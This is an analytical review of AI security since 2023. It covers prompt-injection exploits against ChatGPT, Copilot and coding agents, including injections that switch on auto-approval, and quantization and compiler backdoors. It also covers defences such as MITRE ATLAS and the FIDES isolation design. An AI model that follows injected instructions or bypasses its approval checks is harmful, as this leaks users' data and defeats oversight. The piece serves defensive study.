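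Researchers have carried out attacks like this on real products. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises daily reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published in the first half of August 2025. ChatGPT loaded pictures only from approved addresses, but the list included a Microsoft cloud service where anyone could rent storage and read the access logs, so Rehberger could use pictures to extract private data. GitHub Copilot normally asked before running commands, but an injection could make it edit its own settings and turn on automatic approval. Vendors fixed some of the flaws, but many did not do so within the 90 or 120 days they had. Willison suspects that the remaining fixes would have made the tools much less useful.

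These results weaken the commentary's caution that getting from an injection to undetected network access takes a sophisticated attacker. A coding agent can run commands and often has access to a developer's passwords, and Rehberger used injections to gain remote control of both OpenHands and Google's Jules. Agents with wide permissions therefore do much of what once required a skilled attacker. Moving through a company's network unnoticed is still hard, especially if the agent runs on an isolated machine, but the thief in the bid example doesn't need to enter the network.

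Adoption has grown as well as access. In 2023, Tsamados and colleagues cited over 100 million ChatGPT users and wrote that Gmail alone exposed 1.8 billion people to language models. The Gmail number appears to include account holders who don't use the AI features, so it overstates the exposure. Growth in open models is easier to follow. Hugging Face had about 148,000 models and datasets in March 2023, and about 2.1 million models alone by January 2026. Kellas and colleagues counted 2,296 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads when their data began in 2023, and 16,661 in March 2025. None of these numbers measures how many models can read private data and act on it, which matters more for security.

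### Did the security profession ignore the problem?

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, left weaknesses in AI systems out of the 2022 threat report that Tsamados and colleagues criticise, but it had already covered them elsewhere. Its *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) is devoted to threats to AI, including data poisoning and manipulated inputs, and identifies the AI supply chain as a particular concern. A year later the agency published a guide to securing machine learning, which it announced in *Artificial Intelligence: How to make Machine Learning Cyber Secure?* The guide covers 40 common algorithms, the threats to them and possible defences. The 2022 omission shows only that ENISA did not yet rank attacks on AI among the main threats to everyone.

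The agency's general reports have since moved closer to what the commentary called for. Gooding, in *ENISA's 2025 Threat Landscape*, says the 2025 edition treats AI as both a tool and a target. Pogorelec (2026), in *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target*, reports that the 2026 edition includes "growing misuse of AI systems" among the main threats, though that phrase could refer mainly to criminals using AI.

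There was also a good reason to rank these attacks low. In the 2022 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that academic attacks on AI rely on mathematics that real attackers have little need for. Smith and Ingram explain that someone who already has access to a system can usually do more by tampering with the software around the model. In late 2022, for example, an attacker needed no knowledge of machine learning to attack PyTorch users. The attacker uploaded a fake package with the same name as a PyTorch component, and some users' computers installed it instead of the real one. The fake package then sent out usernames, system settings and private files.

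Intrusion statistics are consistent with this. ENISA analysed 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* reports that phishing accounts for 60% of intrusions, exploited software flaws for 21%, botnets for 10% and malicious applications for 8%. Everything else makes up about 1%, although an email that tricks an AI assistant might well be counted as phishing.

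This argument explains the past better than it predicts the future. Prompt injection requires no gradients and is about as simple as phishing, so attackers who prefer easy methods should adopt it once it is profitable. Some seem to be preparing, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing indirect injection tools to use against AI agents.

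### Has the crisis come?

A crisis is systemic if a weakness in one shared component harms many organisations at about the same time. The harm has to be real, such as stolen data, lost money or interrupted work. A successful demonstration is evidence of risk, but it does not count as harm.

Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists of demonstrations. Smith and Ingram describe a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot, an office assistant, that could have leaked data. The flaw comes close to the systemic pattern because so many offices use Copilot, but Smith and Ingram report a vulnerability, not a theft. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One target was Anthropic's browser agent. Constantin traces all four attacks to the same flaw, which supports the claim that the products share a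 weakness, but again the attackers were researchers.

Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes an accidental leak with no attacker involved. When a coding assistant could not find a settings file during a routine code review, it read far more of the computer's settings than it needed and exposed live passwords. Wide permissions made the leak possible.

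In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company called this an anti-abuse measure and promised to stop. Tsamados and colleagues worried about this kind of dependence, in which one cloud provider can reach many customers' agents at once. The prompts may not have obtained any data, and the report does not establish that customers suffered losses.

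None of these cases meets the definition, so the record does not show that the predicted crisis has arrived. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed, since an assistant acts through its user's own account and its requests can look like normal work. Assistants share the weakness and have wide permissions, but criminals seem to lack a strong reason to switch to attacking them, because deceiving people still works so well. That may change as people let assistants handle their email, since the assistant will then read phishing messages first.

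## The seven recommendations and what has become of them

Tsamados and colleagues address recommendations 1 to 5 to model providers, 1 and 6 to developers, and 1 and 7 to policymakers. They address none to organisations that buy AI assistants, although they blame these organisations for rushing to use language models before mapping the threats. The division is also imprecise in places. For example, they assign isolating the model to providers, but much of that work falls to companies that build applications on a rented model.

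### A shared record of attacks

A threat model describes who might attack a system, how, and with what result. Under Recommendation 1, everyone involved should use real cases to build one for AI and report what they find to shared databases, so that each team doesn't have to discover the same attacks for itself. Security teams had long had such databases for ordinary software.

The nearest equivalent for AI was ATLAS, a catalogue run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It copies the layout of MITRE's ATT&CK, which security teams use to look up how intruders operate. Each column is an attacker's goal, such as getting in or stealing data, and the entries below it are ways to achieve it. Tsamados and colleagues complained that ATLAS lacked contributions and that its entries were not systematically based on real examples. This was a little unfair, since MITRE (2021) already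 listed 15 case studies, and its technique pages showed how attackers had used each technique in those cases. The commentary also illustrates ATLAS with a chart of its 2020 predecessor, which has no entry for prompt injection.

ATLAS has grown quickly, particularly in the past year. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counts 33 case studies in September 2025, and CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* counts 57 in the May 2026 release. An undated guide, EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, counts 68. These numbers do not measure how often criminals attack AI, because the case studies include attacks that companies staged on their own systems. MITRE now grades techniques by the strength of the evidence, and the grade "feasible" means a technique has worked in research.

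Reporting has improved too. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID, 2024) worked with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase to set up a system for collecting reports of AI incidents. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and has a faster procedure for investigating major incidents. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes an investigation of incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous supervision. MITRE's analysts looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, because blocking one could stop many different attacks.

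Attacks on AI have also entered the main ATT&CK catalogue, which far more security teams consult. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces AI-focused techniques in the October release. A Japanese report on the release, *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), lists prompt injection and data theft through AI agents among these techniques.

OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common software weaknesses, published its first top ten for language-model applications in 2023, and the commentary cites it in a footnote. Prompt injection ranked first in both that list and the 2025 edition. OWASP's list helps a developer decide which weaknesses to focus on, while ATLAS shows the steps of an attack in order, so a defender can check which steps would have been noticed.

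Providers still share more about attacks made with their models than about attacks on them. For instance, Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a year of investigations into people who used AI for hacking. That is useful to defenders, but the commentary addresses a different problem. Even so, recommendation 1 is closer to being fulfilled than any of the others.

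### Telling customers about weaknesses

Recommendation 2 asks providers to disclose their models' main weaknesses clearly and to give users security tips. A firm has no reason to restrict its AI assistant if it doesn't know that an email from a stranger can steer it. In 2023, OpenAI's security portal described 15 categories of protection but mentioned neither prompt injection nor model poisoning.

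Disclosure of prompt injection has improved a great deal. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI gives resistance rates for direct and indirect injection. Specialists can compare these rates between models, but the rates are less useful to an office manager, who needs to know what the assistant could do to the firm on the rare occasion when an attack succeeds. That depends on the assistant's permissions, which the model's provider often does not know.

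Providers now also give users advice. In December 2025, OpenAI advised users of its Atlas browser to limit the accounts they leave logged in, give the agent narrow instructions and read confirmation requests carefully. The advice to limit access is the soundest, because it protects users even if they don't notice an attack. Relying on confirmation requests is less sound, because people who see many of them start approving them without reading.

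### Access for auditors

Recommendation 3 is the only one that calls for a mandatory measure. Providers with many users "should be required" to give qualified auditors regular access to their models and datasets, so that a flaw in a model does not spread unnoticed to every application that depends on it. Audits would make such a model less opaque, but it would remain a single point of failure.

The European Union's AI Act partly meets this recommendation. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act made fines available from August 2026. The European Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate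 it, but only to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, and developers do the routine testing themselves.

The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026 is weaker. The Next Web reported, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and that the Call sets no deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google and Meta did not.

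None of this gives auditors regular access to training data, where they could contribute most. Outsiders can already test for prompt injection through the ordinary product, as the public competitions show, but looking for poisoning requires access to the data. Even with access, the search would be hard if a few hundred planted documents among billions are enough to create a backdoor.

### Isolating the model

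Recommendation 4 is for platforms to separate the model from critical systems and data, check model files for backdoors, and log what the model does so that someone can spot malicious instructions. Unlike the others, it is based on the assumption that some attacks will succeed, and it limits what they can achieve.

A simple sandbox is little use for an assistant whose job is to read mail and search files, so researchers have moved the barrier inside the application. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

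*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a design built at Microsoft that follows this principle. An ordinary program, which prompts cannot influence, labels every piece of data with whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result counts as trusted only if all the sources are, and only people who may read every source may read the result. For example, if Ann and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla may read another, a text made from both can go only to Ben.

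Before the agent uses a tool, the program checks the labels against two rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision.
- If S is the set of people allowed to read some data and R is the set of people who would receive it, the agent may send the data only if R ⊆ S, meaning that every recipient is allowed to read it.

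A developer can apply either rule or both, depending on the tool.

These checks alone would severely limit an assistant, because reading a single outside email would make everything it did afterwards untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. When the construction firm's assistant summarises the morning's email, the planning model receives only a placeholder for the outsider's message. It passes the placeholder to a second model, which reads the message and writes the summary. The second model may follow the hidden instructions, but it has no tools, so it cannot search for the bid or contact the attacker's server.

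Some tasks require information from the message. The planner can then send the second model a question that allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer, such as whether the email contains a meeting request. An attacker can falsify the answer, but one bit is too small to carry a command. If the planner has to read the whole message, everything it does next counts as untrusted, and the program blocks consequential actions.

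Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. When the researchers kept the text hidden but turned off the checks, 21 injections succeeded. The protection made the agent much less useful. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed when not under attack.

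| Simulated setting | Ordinary agent | FIDES with checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Many of the lost banking tasks involved reading a file and following the instructions in it. FIDES is supposed to refuse these, because it can't distinguish a supplier's bill from a forged one. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mishandled the names that stood for hidden text. A better model helps with those, and OpenAI's o1 raised the completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

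The zero may not carry over to a real firm, because the researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels fitted the attacks perfectly. A firm has to label its data without knowing where an attack will come from, and an outsider's file in a folder marked as trusted would get through. Text in a malicious email can also still make the summary of that email false. By default, FIDES does not check the assistant's final answer to the user. A developer can add that check, and an application that loads pictures in answers would need it, because a picture's web address could carry private data out of the firm. The design also does not protect against jailbreaks, because it treats the user's input as trusted.

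Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like the one in the table overstate the drawbacks of protecting agents. In practice, developers limit what unprotected agents can do. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, asks the user before using any tool that does more than read. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks without help. FIDES completed 50.1%, because it needed approval only when an action would break a rule.

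Kolluri and colleagues' own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It runs on top of FIDES, but the planning model is given the rules in advance and can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This makes a mistake more serious, because a user who misses a hidden instruction in the email approves that too. In their tests, Kolluri and colleagues assume that users always catch malicious requests, which favors every agent in the comparison.

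Isolation has almost no drawbacks when the agent doesn't need to act on what strangers write. In a second set of tests, agents had to upvote or comment on posts on simulated websites. Between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks diverted the ordinary agent, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent.

The recommendation to keep logs seems to have had less effect. CyberDefenders writes that most security teams find that nobody is recording queries to their models or reviewing prompts and tool use. It sells training and gives no figures, but a gap that wide would be serious, because a record of what an assistant read just before it leaked a bid may be the only trace of the attack.

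### Checking models before using them

Recommendation 5 is that platforms such as Hugging Face should verify where models and datasets come from, and compare models so that users can find hidden changes. Recommendation 6 is that developers should prefer reputable sources and run anything else in a sandbox. Both address the malicious files and backdoored models that strangers can upload.

Hugging Face has done most about the files, by scanning uploads and adopting a safer default format. For the models, Smith and Ingram recommend digital signatures or checksums, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file. A valid signature shows who published a model and that nobody has changed it since, but a dishonest publisher can also sign a poisoned model. Comparing a model with the original does not reveal a backdoor either, because developers adapt existing models by retraining them,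 which can change a very large number of parameters at once, so differences are normal.

Sandboxing works well against malicious files because they do their damage when a computer loads them. Keeping software up to date is not enough on its own. Smith and Ingram describe how Keras, a popular programming library, gained a safe mode that blocks hidden code but still loaded model files from older versions with the old, vulnerable method, so an attacker only had to supply a file in the old format. A sandbox protects much less against a backdoor in the parameters, because the developer eventually has to use the model's output outside the sandbox.

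### Datasets and programming tools

In recommendation 7, Tsamados and colleagues ask policymakers to create security teams that help look after popular datasets, the Python language and PyTorch. Almost everyone who builds models shares these, but no single company has to pay for their upkeep. They also ask for standards for randomness, compilers and quantization. They do not explain this request, but researchers have demonstrated attacks on all three.

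Quantization rounds a model's parameters so that it runs on cheaper hardware. An attacker can first train a model that misbehaves after rounding, then retrain the full version to behave well while keeping each parameter within the range that rounds to the same value. For example, a parameter that rounds to 2 might be allowed to move only between 1.5 and 2.5. Anyone who tests the published model sees good behaviour, but a user who quantizes it to fit a laptop gets the malicious version. Egashira and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this on language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*.

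A compiler translates a model into instructions for a particular chip. Clifford and colleagues showed in *ImpNet* (2022) that a malicious compiler can insert a backdoor that no inspection of the training data or the original parameters would reveal. Randomness matters because training programs normally shuffle their examples. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) that an attacker who controls the order can damage a model or plant a backdoor without changing any of the data.

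Governments have mostly contributed terminology. In November 2026 the US standards institute NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a draft catalogue of attacks on AI and defences against them. One co-author is from the British AI Security Institute. NIST (2026) says the draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents and should inform later standards. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

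Publicly funded work on the tools themselves is harder to find. The US National Science Foundation recommended a $1.5 million grant to the Python Software Foundation for the security of Python and its package index. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation announced that it had withdrawn its proposal because the terms would have barred it from running diversity programmes. Three months later Anthropic, which depends on Python, gave it the same amount, so the work is going ahead without government money.

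### The missing request to slow down

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo criticize "unrestrained adoption" in their title, but none of their seven recommendations is to slow adoption. There is a good case for this choice, since adoption was already well under way and a call to stop would probably have changed nothing. A firm can restrict an assistant's permissions today, without waiting for its competitors or for a law. Strict isolation also restrains adoption, because it keeps firms from handing the riskiest tasks to an assistant. FIDES, for example, would not let an assistant pay a bill merely because a file contained an instruction to do so.

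In 2023, Tsamados and colleagues had no design like FIDES to cite. They wrote that nobody had established how far language models were compatible with network segmentation and similar practices, and that finding out should be a top priority. Until somebody did, a firm could follow recommendation 4 reliably only by keeping the model disconnected from its mail and files, a conclusion the commentary does not draw.

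It could have done so without calling for a moratorium, by recommending only that any model that reads outsiders' text be kept away from private data and consequential actions until someone had shown how to isolate it. Public chatbots and writing aids could have carried on as before. This would have delayed some popular products, and many companies would have ignored it. But buyers, the group the seven recommendations leave out, would have learned which uses were dangerous.

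### What remains of the 2019 measures

In 2019, Taddeo and colleagues had proposed stricter measures for AI that protects critical infrastructure: in-house development, adversarial training and constant comparison with a clone. These were already becoming less strict by 2021, when a task force with Taddeo on its advisory board repeated them in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Pupillo, Fantin and colleagues, 2021) but accepted "punctual checks", meaning occasional ones, as an alternative to constant monitoring.

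The 2023 list retains monitoring, in the form of logs, and partly retains the clone, in the idea of comparing models on sharing platforms. It replaces in-house development with checks on models built by others. Its removal of adversarial training looks like a mistake in hindsight, since OpenAI credits this method for GPT-6 Astra's much better resistance to prompt injection.
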